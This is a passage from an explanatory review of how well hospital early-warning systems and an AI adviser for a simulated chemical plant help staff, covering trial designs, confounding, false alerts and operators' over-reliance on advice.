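The disagreement with Epic came partly from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be meaningful for patients or hospitals. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

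In a later study, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert that only repeated the doctor's suspicion. Such a model can look accurate on past records but give staff little new information.

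Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees and adjusts to each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). In each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients with sepsis | Median warning time |
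|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which can indicate sepsis. The new version therefore seems to give staff more information they don't already have.

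Staff who move between hospitals can't read the score as a probability. A score of 30 is more than twice the alert threshold at Michigan but below the threshold at Emory. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make the rest more accurate.

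These figures may also make the model look better than it is. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make the patient count as a sepsis case, and the alert would then be scored as correct. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second version reduces deaths.

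### Nurses who screen the alerts first

Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider with 21 hospitals in northern California, did measure deaths. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes its program, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the program calculates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. At this threshold, it raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detects 49% of declines.

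A threshold of 8% makes sense if missing a decline is about 11.5 times as harmful as a needless check. Needless checks on a busy ward take nurses away from other patients and may lead them to ignore the next alert. Kaiser therefore hid the scores and alerts from ward staff and had specially trained nurses monitor them remotely.

When an alert appears, a remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient following a set procedure and calls the physician. The physician may start a rescue plan, which can include a move to intensive care, or ask palliative care specialists to see the patient. The remote nurse follows the case to make sure staff complete the steps. Rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients.

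A second team can filter out many false alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 of every 100 alerts are real, and that the remote nurses pass on 14 of those and 20 of the 85 false ones. The hospital then receives 34 alerts, of which 41% are real instead of 15%. This should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but it takes up the remote nurses' time and one patient is missed. Escobar and colleagues point out that Kaiser could spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which many other providers can't do.

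Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, after trying an earlier form at the other two. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient triggered an alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered one if the program had been running. In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that the program prevented three deaths for every 1,000 patients on the wards.

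This was not a randomized trial. Only the order of the first three hospitals was random, and many of the comparison patients came from earlier years, when care may have been worse. The researchers adjusted for trends over time and also looked at patients who never reached the alert threshold, whose death rate hardly changed. If care at Kaiser's hospitals had been improving for everyone, those patients should have benefited too, so this is fairly good evidence that the program itself saved lives.

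How it did so is less clear. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in measurements or treatments that would explain the lower death rate, and could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. They also could not separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the remote nurses, the rapid-response nurses or the greater use of palliative care. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits the way staff worked together as well as the software.

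### Why a quick response can mislead researchers

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert that prompts staff for a response. At one hospital it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The main study of TREWS, published in 2022, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics.

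After adjustment for symptoms and severity, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays. But TREWS was running for both groups, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than patients with and without the alert.

Clinicians may respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. Suppose the alert has no effect on 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have typical symptoms, and 10% of them die. Sepsis is hard to recognize in the other 400, and 25% of them die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 30% of the difficult ones.

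| Alert confirmed | Typical cases | Difficult cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 480 | 120 | 78 | 13% |
| Later or never | 120 | 280 | 82 | 20.5% |

The quick group's death rate is 7.5 points lower, although the alert saved nobody. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the difficulty of the case, affects both the response and the outcome. Confounding can also make quick responses seem harmful, since clinicians may hurry to the patients who look closest to death. Adjusting for severity helps only if the record contains whatever made clinicians hurry.

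Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that the TREWS study should have used the lactate test orders in patients' records. Doctors who already suspect sepsis often order this test, and the study did not adjust for whether anyone had done so. To show how much this could matter, they simulated alerts by coin flip in more than 650,000 emergency visits across two health systems. They assigned 60% of patients who already had a lactate result above a certain level to the "early response" group and everyone else to the comparison group.

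In one health system, 3.3% of the "early response" group died, compared with 6.4% of the others. In the second, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. An alert could not have caused these differences, because neither system had one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity, but disappeared once they adjusted for whether doctors had measured lactate.

This convincingly shows that the design can produce a large false benefit. It doesn't show that TREWS's benefit was false, because Nemati and colleagues built the bias into their groups by sorting patients on lactate. Two of them had founded a company that works on sepsis software. The TREWS researchers disputed the criticism, though they too had called for large randomized trials.

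*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) still uses the same weak design as the TREWS study. It reports on 2,906 ward patients flagged by an AI program. About 1.1% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.1% of the rest. Timing may also bias this comparison, because a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert has had little time to be reassessed or treated, and so is more likely to be counted in the second group.

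Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, set out the plan for a better test, the VITAL-MD trial at several South Korean hospitals. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the alert, in random order. Whether a patient counts as having had the alert will therefore depend on the date and site, not on how quickly someone responded.

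### CONCERN and the nurse's worry

CONCERN, a program that bases its predictions on how nurses behave, has already gone through a large randomized trial. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and adds comments that the rules do not require. Other staff rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. CONCERN was trained on 217,166 past hospital stays to recognize the charting patterns that tended to come before a death, a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an emergency transfer.

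The first Epic model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, but its alert went back to the doctor who already had the suspicion. CONCERN shows a nurse's suspicion to everyone who treats the patient. A similar signal can be useless or valuable depending on who sees it. CONCERN's signal will still come too late if the nurse has called the doctor before the charting changes.

CONCERN shows a small icon beside each patient's name on the list that staff see when they log in. Green means low risk, yellow increased risk and red high risk. The color is updated every hour, and staff can double-click the icon to see what the color is based on. The icon works like a three-level likelihood alarm, but it never interrupts staff.

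Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in 74 units of four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial randomly assigned whole units rather than individual patients. Staff in 37 units saw the icon for a year, and staff in the other 37 did not. The hospitals' rules on when to call for help were the same in both groups. The trial excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated or who were receiving only comfort care.

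| First serious event | With the icon (33,024 stays) | Without (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that doctors who saw the icon moved patients to intensive care earlier, while treatment could still save them. At Kaiser, however, admissions to intensive care fell along with deaths. Either pattern could be right for the patients involved, so a change in transfers alone does not show whether a program is working.

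NEJM Journal Watch estimates one death avoided for every 250 patients, based on death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it. That is probably a little too favorable, because the units without the icon included 12 intensive care units, where more patients die, and the units with it included nine. After adjustment for this difference, the reduction was 36%, which from a rate of 0.95% is about one death avoided for every 300 patients.

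The way the trial counted deaths is a bigger concern. The analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so a patient who had an emergency transfer to intensive care and later died there counted only as a transfer. Transfers were more common with the icon, which could have made deaths look rarer. At the other group's rates, the icon group would have had about 130 more deaths and 60 fewer transfers than it did, so uncounted deaths after the extra transfers could explain only part of the difference. Still, a count of everyone who died in the hospital would be more convincing.

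Rossetti and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for length of stay. They say stays were 11.2% shorter with the icon, but their averages, 157.9 hours with it and 172.7 without, show a reduction of only 8.6%. Either reduction would be useful.

Despite these doubts, CONCERN provides the strongest evidence of the four programs and comes closest to testing a display. The units followed the same rules with and without the icon, but the icon also gave staff a new prediction. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the colors mattered, or whether a daily list of the patients who worried the nurses would have worked as well.

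### Why some alerts help and others don't

Accuracy matters, but it can't fully explain whether an alert helps patients. The Advance Alert Monitor had an AUC of 0.82 and missed half of all declines. The second Epic model did at least as well in all four health systems, although it predicts a different event, and nobody yet knows whether it saves lives. The first Epic model was too inaccurate for its alerts to help many patients, however staff responded.

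Sending alerts to a dedicated team isn't always enough either. In a 2014 randomized trial by Kollef and others, cited by Escobar and colleagues, a rapid-response team received automatic alerts about some patients and not others. Patients in the alert group had shorter stays but were no less likely to die or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate benefit. Another hospital automated a score like the one English nurses use and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated its nurses, who largely ignored the score.

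Randomized trials of sepsis alerts have been disappointing on the whole. A review that combined seven of them found that patients in the alert groups received antibiotics about five minutes earlier and went home about a quarter of a day sooner. One physician, commenting on the review in McMaster PLUS, a service in which physicians rate new research, thought the trials were too prone to bias and too imprecise for the results to matter.

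Treating patients five minutes sooner is too small a change to visibly reduce deaths. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If the delay causes the whole increase, treatment five minutes sooner would reduce deaths by about a third of one percent. A trial would need a very large number of patients to detect that reduction.

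Some alerts speed up treatment more noticeably. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% of the others. Most patients in both groups were already getting prompt treatment, so there was little room for improvement.

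Kaiser's program and CONCERN have the best evidence of fewer deaths, and neither interrupts ward staff with automatic pop-ups. Kaiser filtered its alerts, prescribed a response and gave the work to nurses with no other patients. CONCERN did none of this, so if its result holds, a hospital can benefit from a score without extra staff or a fixed procedure. Both programs may have worked because staff learned something new from the warnings at a time when they could act on it. Two successes are too few to confirm this, especially since the Kollef trial also sent its alerts to a team that was available to respond, and it did not reduce deaths.

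At the first two hospitals where Kaiser tried the program, clinicians saw the scores directly, updated every six hours. Kaiser then switched to hourly scores screened by remote nurses at its other hospitals. The researchers left the first two hospitals out of their main analysis because the procedures differed. Randomly assigning hospitals to each version, with the same rapid-response staff, could have shown whether screening by a second team works better than showing clinicians the score.

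Hiding an alert from some wards can also fail to isolate the effect of the display. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial in which a sepsis alert ran on all wards, but staff on the comparison wards could not see it. On the other wards, the visible alert also led staff through a structured assessment and recommended tests and treatment. A test of the display alone would give both groups the same prediction and instructions and change only the format, such as showing a percentage to one group and a color to the other.

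## A simulated chemical plant: an AI system that recommends what to do

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends an exact valve setting to operators of a simulated chemical plant. Most hospital alerts, by contrast, direct staff to a patient and leave the treatment to them. The software, built by researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin, infers a fault and calculates the expected utility of possible responses, as Vista does. Unlike Vista's designers, these researchers compared people with and without the software.

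### Three failures and four control rooms

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections, including a methanol tank and a reactor, and 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. The operator controls the plant through mimics. A separate support screen shows the alarm list, a production graph and, in some versions, the procedures.

Two of the three failures affect the methanol tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen has to flow in to fill the space. Otherwise the pressure falls, air may leak in and form a flammable mixture, and the tank may collapse. In the first scenario, the automatic nitrogen control fails and the operator has to set the flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen source fails and the operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start.

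The third scenario begins when a temperature controller fails in the heat recovery section. The operator can't fix it from the control room and has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the site. The operator must keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood until the scenario ends at 18 minutes.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering and a few university staff. Each had an hour of training and then about an hour for the three scenarios. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with one more aid than the last.

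| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritized | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritized by color | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritized by color | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritized by color | On screen | Yes |

### From conflicting readings to a valve setting

The adviser is built around a dynamic influence diagram, which repeats an influence diagram like those described for Vista once for each of the next ten minutes. It runs on software from Hugin Expert, which employed two of the researchers.

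The program detects faults by looking for readings that do not fit together. For two readings e₁ and e₂, it calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) ÷ P(e₁ and e₂)]

The product on the left is how often the readings would coincide if they were unrelated. The probability on the right is how often they should coincide according to the model. A result above zero means the combination is suspiciously rare.

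Suppose, using invented figures, that automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 3.8% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow at about 4 cubic meters an hour, so in the model they coincide only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is the natural log of 3.8/0.1, or about 3.6, and the program reports an anomaly.

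The program then adds a possible fault to the calculation. Suppose the controller is in a failed state 0.1% of the time, and a failure produces this pair of readings in nine cases out of ten. Including the failure lowers the conflict to about −3.2. The readings and the fault fit together much better than unrelated events would, so the program identifies the controller as the cause.

This method could help with a weakness of Vista, which would have attributed an unforeseen fault to one of the faults on its list. If no listed fault removes the conflict, the list may be incomplete, but the published algorithm has no step for that case.

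Next, the program predicts what each possible action would do to the tank over ten minutes. Most of these predictions rely on physics, so the designers did not need records of past accidents. The pressure, for example, follows from the gas law P = nRT ÷ V, where n is the amount of nitrogen, R a constant, T the temperature and V the space above the liquid. The model treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe and anything below 96,800 as certain disaster. If no nitrogen enters, the pressure falls from the middle of the safe range to the disaster level when V grows by about 5%.

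Each bad outcome has a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion, and the program recommends the action with the highest expected utility. The calculation assumes that the operator will also make the right decision in every later minute, so it may overestimate how well things will turn out if the operator hesitates. Horvitz and Barry had proposed predicting what the operator would actually do.

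The diagram sorts quantities into ranges to keep its tables small, so it can recommend only a range of settings. A controller trained by deep reinforcement learning supplies an exact setting. It learned by trial and error, with a penalty that grew as the plant's readings moved away from their targets. The adviser uses the controller's setting only if it falls within the diagram's recommended range, and otherwise shows just the range.

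In the first scenario, the nitrogen flow drops while automatic control is still on. The program detects the conflict and finds that a failed controller would explain it. The diagram recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic meters an hour. The learned controller proposes 5.6, which is within that range, so the operator sees the fault, the instruction to switch to manual and the proposed setting.

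The range check is a sensible precaution because nobody can easily inspect how the learned controller arrives at its setting, but it catches only large errors. A setting of 4.1 would pass even if 5.6 were much better, and if the diagram's range were wrong, the check would reject a correct setting.

### An instruction without a probability

Operators apparently never saw the adviser's probabilities. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suggestion box with a short procedure, the cause of the predicted failure and the exact setting. A button for acknowledging the advice blinks when the advice changes. Neither description of the display includes a probability. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say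 the model could also supply the likelihood and timing of events, but warn that too much information could overwhelm the operator.

An instruction saves the operator from having to work out what to do from a probability, which is valuable when time is short. But advice based on a 55% chance looks the same as advice based on a 99% chance.

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen source fails. The first readings would fit a failed controller equally well, and the program diagnoses a failed controller. Ten seconds later the flow is still low, so the program changes its diagnosis to a failed source and recommends starting the backup. It also recommends reducing the pump's power, so that less methanol leaves the tank and the pressure falls more slowly while the backup starts.

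Vista would have shown both explanations as bars. An operator who saw a 60% chance of a failed controller and a 40% chance of a failed source could have prepared to switch to the backup while trying the manual setting. The adviser's operator had no reason to prepare for the switch. But the adviser corrected itself within seconds, while Vista could freeze a wrong diagnosis.

### Faster on the two simpler failures

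Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had the adviser, and analyzed the times of 21 people in each group. They give no unit for the times, but the definitions in a follow-up, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), imply that the times are in seconds from the start of the fault.

| Average time | Without adviser | With adviser | p-value |
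|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: switch to manual | 276 | 107 | under 0.01 |
| Scenario 1: correct the flow | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Scenario 2: switch to manual | 267 | 63 | under 0.01 |
| Scenario 2: switch to backup | 361 | 155 | under 0.01 |
| Scenario 3: switch to manual | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Scenario 3: last action | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

In the first two scenarios, people with the adviser reacted much faster, but their times varied widely. The standard deviation for the first switch was 131 seconds, larger than the average, so some people probably acted at once while others took about as long as those without advice.

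The last row may even favor the group without the adviser. The 2025 paper calls this measure survival time in the third scenario, meaning how long the operator kept the temperature under control, so longer is better. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, people with the adviser lost control sooner, although the difference was not significant. The overall performance ratings in that scenario did not differ (p = 1.00).

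The experiment also can't show how much of the speed came from the recommendation. According to Abbas and colleagues, the adviser could identify a failure before any alarm sounded, so its users could start responding earlier. A group that received only an early warning, or an early diagnosis without instructions, would have shown whether the instructions added anything.

Speed matters only if it leads to a better result for the plant. Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences, averaged over the scenarios, were nearly the same with and without the adviser. In their 2025 follow-up, Amazu and colleagues looked at each scenario separately and compared all four groups, using data from 87 of the 92 participants. These were the main significant differences.

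| Aid added | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures |
| On-screen procedures | Faster correction | Fewer very good and fewer poor results | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI adviser | Faster recovery, fewer alarms | Faster recovery, more accurate settings, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The adviser therefore improved the outcome in the second scenario, where a slow response could let air into the tank, but it did not significantly reduce the share of people who failed in any scenario. The only aid that significantly reduced that share was color-coding the alarms by priority, during the alarm flood in the third scenario.

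The fall in failures may be due to chance. It was only moderately convincing (p = 0.034), and the three comparisons involve 96 statistical tests, of which about five would look significant by chance alone. The adviser's effects on speed are too strong to dismiss as chance. Still, these data give a plant that has not yet prioritized its alarms little reason to buy an AI adviser first.

A different kind of support did reduce errors in an older experiment by Hsieh and others, which Abbas and colleagues describe. It involved 32 graduate students in a simulated nuclear plant. Software that helped them identify the right procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%. This help was closer to a diagnosis than to an instruction, since the students still had to follow the procedure themselves. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which kind of help is better.

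### Why the adviser helped least in the alarm flood

The third scenario was the most like a real emergency, and the adviser had little measurable benefit there. This may be partly because its advice was hard for a person to follow. In a test by Abbas and colleagues, the learned controller kept the reactor's temperature down by changing the cooling setting constantly and abruptly, which is easy for a computer but hard for someone who also has to handle alarms and call a supervisor. In the alarm flood, people with the adviser made less accurate adjustments and reported a higher workload than in the tank scenarios.

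Participants were also poor at ignoring other alarms. Amazu and colleagues report that the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none concentrated on it alone.

Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software control the plant in such cases or leaving the problem to the operator. The ethylene plant experiment gives some support to the first option, because automating the shutdown helped. But that shutdown was a planned sequence of known steps. A learned controller that adjusts a reactor by itself would need to be reliable in conditions that its training did not cover.

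They also propose software that monitors the operator and offers to take over when it predicts failure. Their model used records of alarms, plant readings and the operator's actions to predict failure in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy. Its usefulness depends on how often operators fail. If operators failed in one emergency out of 100, and the model were right 95.8% of the time about both failures and successes, fewer than one in five of its offers to take over would go to operators who were going to fail.

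### Lower awareness, or different questions?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness with self-ratings after each scenario and questions during the scenarios. The self-ratings did not differ between the groups, but participants with the adviser scored significantly lower overall on the questions. They did worse on monitoring the plant and on their interventions, while scores on planning did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people relied on the adviser too much, and that working through a full procedure takes longer but teaches them more about the situation.

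This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the groups answered different questions. According to Amazu and colleagues, for the first question, people without the adviser had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while people with the adviser had to answer "What is the AI decision support system about?" For the second, people without the adviser had to say why an alarm had sounded, while those with it had to say what the suggestion was and whether it was clear.

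The timing of the questions also differed. Many participants answered the first question around the sixth minute, but those with the adviser could get it as early as the second, after less time to understand the problem. Differences in the questions and their timing may therefore partly explain the lower scores of those with the adviser. A fair test would ask both groups the same questions about the plant at the same times.

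Abbas and colleagues also found that, among people with the adviser, those who acknowledged its suggestions more often tended to score higher on the live questions. If following advice reduced awareness, one would expect them to score lower, but the result makes sense if the questions mostly tested whether people had read the suggestions. The paper's abstract mentions increased situation awareness, although the main comparison found a decrease.

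The evidence on workload is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall NASA Task Load Index score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Only frustration, one of the index's six scales, was lower with the adviser. If the six scales were independent and the adviser had no real effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result. It is reasonable to expect clear instructions to reduce frustration, but that doesn't show that they reduce mental work.

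Physiological measurements give limited evidence that the adviser lowered workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, analysed 41 participants, accounting for each person's state before the alarms or during breaks. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with the adviser (p = 0.003), and smaller pupils often indicate less mental effort.

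Pupils also respond to light, and people with the adviser looked at a different part of the screen. The analysis seems to treat about 91 measurements as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Advice that people missed or distrusted

Amazu and colleagues observed practical problems that the average times do not show. Several participants did not notice the adviser's suggestion at first. Others skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem, or forgot to press the acknowledgment button. Some could not tell whether their actions were working, so they abandoned the recommended steps and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong.

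Many participants who had the adviser preferred the on-screen procedures. Some used both at once and thought they conflicted, probably because the adviser gave a shortened version. A standard procedure starts with troubleshooting and ends with monitoring, while the adviser listed only the actions needed at that moment, so a missing step could look like a contradiction. Participants who saw a conflict tended to stop using the adviser.

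Better design could solve some of these problems. The adviser could mark its steps within the full procedure, so that operators see what it has left out and why. Amazu and colleagues also recommend confirming when an action has worked. In early trials the adviser had no acknowledgment button, and some participants got frustrated and went back to the procedures, but they were calmer once the button was added.

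Ordinary display faults also mattered. The buttons for closing a mimic and for shutting down the whole plant were both blue. One participant who wanted to close the mimic shut down the plant instead, an error that better reasoning by the adviser would not have prevented.

Amazu and colleagues' main advice for such systems is to let people use their own judgment first and show suggestions only when operators ask for help. This might keep operators more involved, but it would sacrifice at least part of the speed that was the adviser's clearest benefit. It also assumes that operators recognize when they need help, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not. A compromise is to show the detected conflict at once and the recommended setting on request. Operators would then get the early warning without being told what to do, but the Turin experiments did not test this.

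Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience favored the adviser. But participants who were more familiar with control rooms rated the adviser as more helpful and used it more. These patterns come from a small group of students, so they are weak evidence of what working operators would do.

### When the advice is wrong

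Over-reliance is harmful when the advice is wrong, and the Turin experiments were not designed to measure that harm. Abbas and colleagues treat the learned controller's settings as ideal for these scenarios, so people who followed them without checking were usually doing the right thing. The adviser came closest to an error in the second scenario, where its first diagnosis was wrong for about ten seconds, and in the third, where its first suggestion did not fix the problem. Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not report how people responded to these changes.

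A simple calculation shows how a test with good advice can hide the problem. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time on familiar faults and 40% on unfamiliar ones. One operator always follows the advice. Another checks it first, accepts 90% of the correct advice, and finds the right action in half of the cases where the advice is wrong.

| Share of correct decisions | Familiar faults | Unfamiliar faults |
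|---|---|---|
| Operator who always follows the advice | 95% | 40% |
| Operator who checks the advice | 88% | 66% |

An experiment with only familiar faults would favor the operator who never checks. Checking becomes better overall once more than about 21% of faults are unfamiliar. That threshold would be lower if mistakes on unfamiliar faults were more serious, and higher if the time spent checking were counted.

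To measure over-reliance, researchers would therefore have to include some wrong advice and report those cases separately. They could also vary whether the screen shows a probability. If the adviser's probabilities were well calibrated, operators could use low ones to decide which advice to check. But the adviser might give wrong advice a high probability when a fault is outside its model. This danger is worth taking seriously because the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues linked more automation to worse recovery when the automation failed.

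### What a single session can miss

Each participant in Turin used the adviser for about an hour, but an operator might use it for years. In that time, operators may learn when to trust it, stop checking its advice or start to ignore it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) explains how such changes can distort an experiment. It reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and finds that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

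They separate the effect of advice into parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators handle emergencies as follows.

| Operator's experience | Emergencies handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Has never had the adviser | 70% |
| Uses the adviser for the first time | 85% |
| Has used it for 50 emergencies | 75% |
| Has used it for 50 emergencies, then loses it | 60% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 15 points. As operators grow used to the adviser, they lose 10 of those points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, so the lasting benefit is only 5 points. The last row shows that operators who lose the adviser do 10 points worse than if they had never had it, perhaps because they are out of practice. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect. A one-hour experiment like the one in Turin would mostly measure the immediate gain.

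A short test could also make the adviser look worse than it is, because people may do badly with an unfamiliar tool and improve with practice. The Turin participants who missed suggestions or forgot the acknowledgment button might have stopped doing so within a week.

Switching the advice on and off at random within a longer trial does not solve the problem, because what people learn from advised decisions carries over to later ones. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and constant use makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that gave advice on half of all decisions would understate the benefit of constant use by 8 points, because operators would become only 10 points more likely to agree with an adviser that is usually right.

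Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the advice, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the advice's immediate effect from habituation and skilling, but the design requires many people. In one simulation, where people gradually came to agree with an algorithm more, it needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than a trial that switched the advice on and off.

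Few plants have nearly that many control-room operators. A more practical test would assign whole crews to work with or without the adviser, because operators who share a control room can influence each other's trust in it. The test would run for several months. Wang and Baiocchi note that comparing people who always have advice with people who never do requires fewer participants, although it measures only the overall effect. Researchers could then put both groups through the same simulated emergencies, some with wrong advice and some with the adviser switched off.
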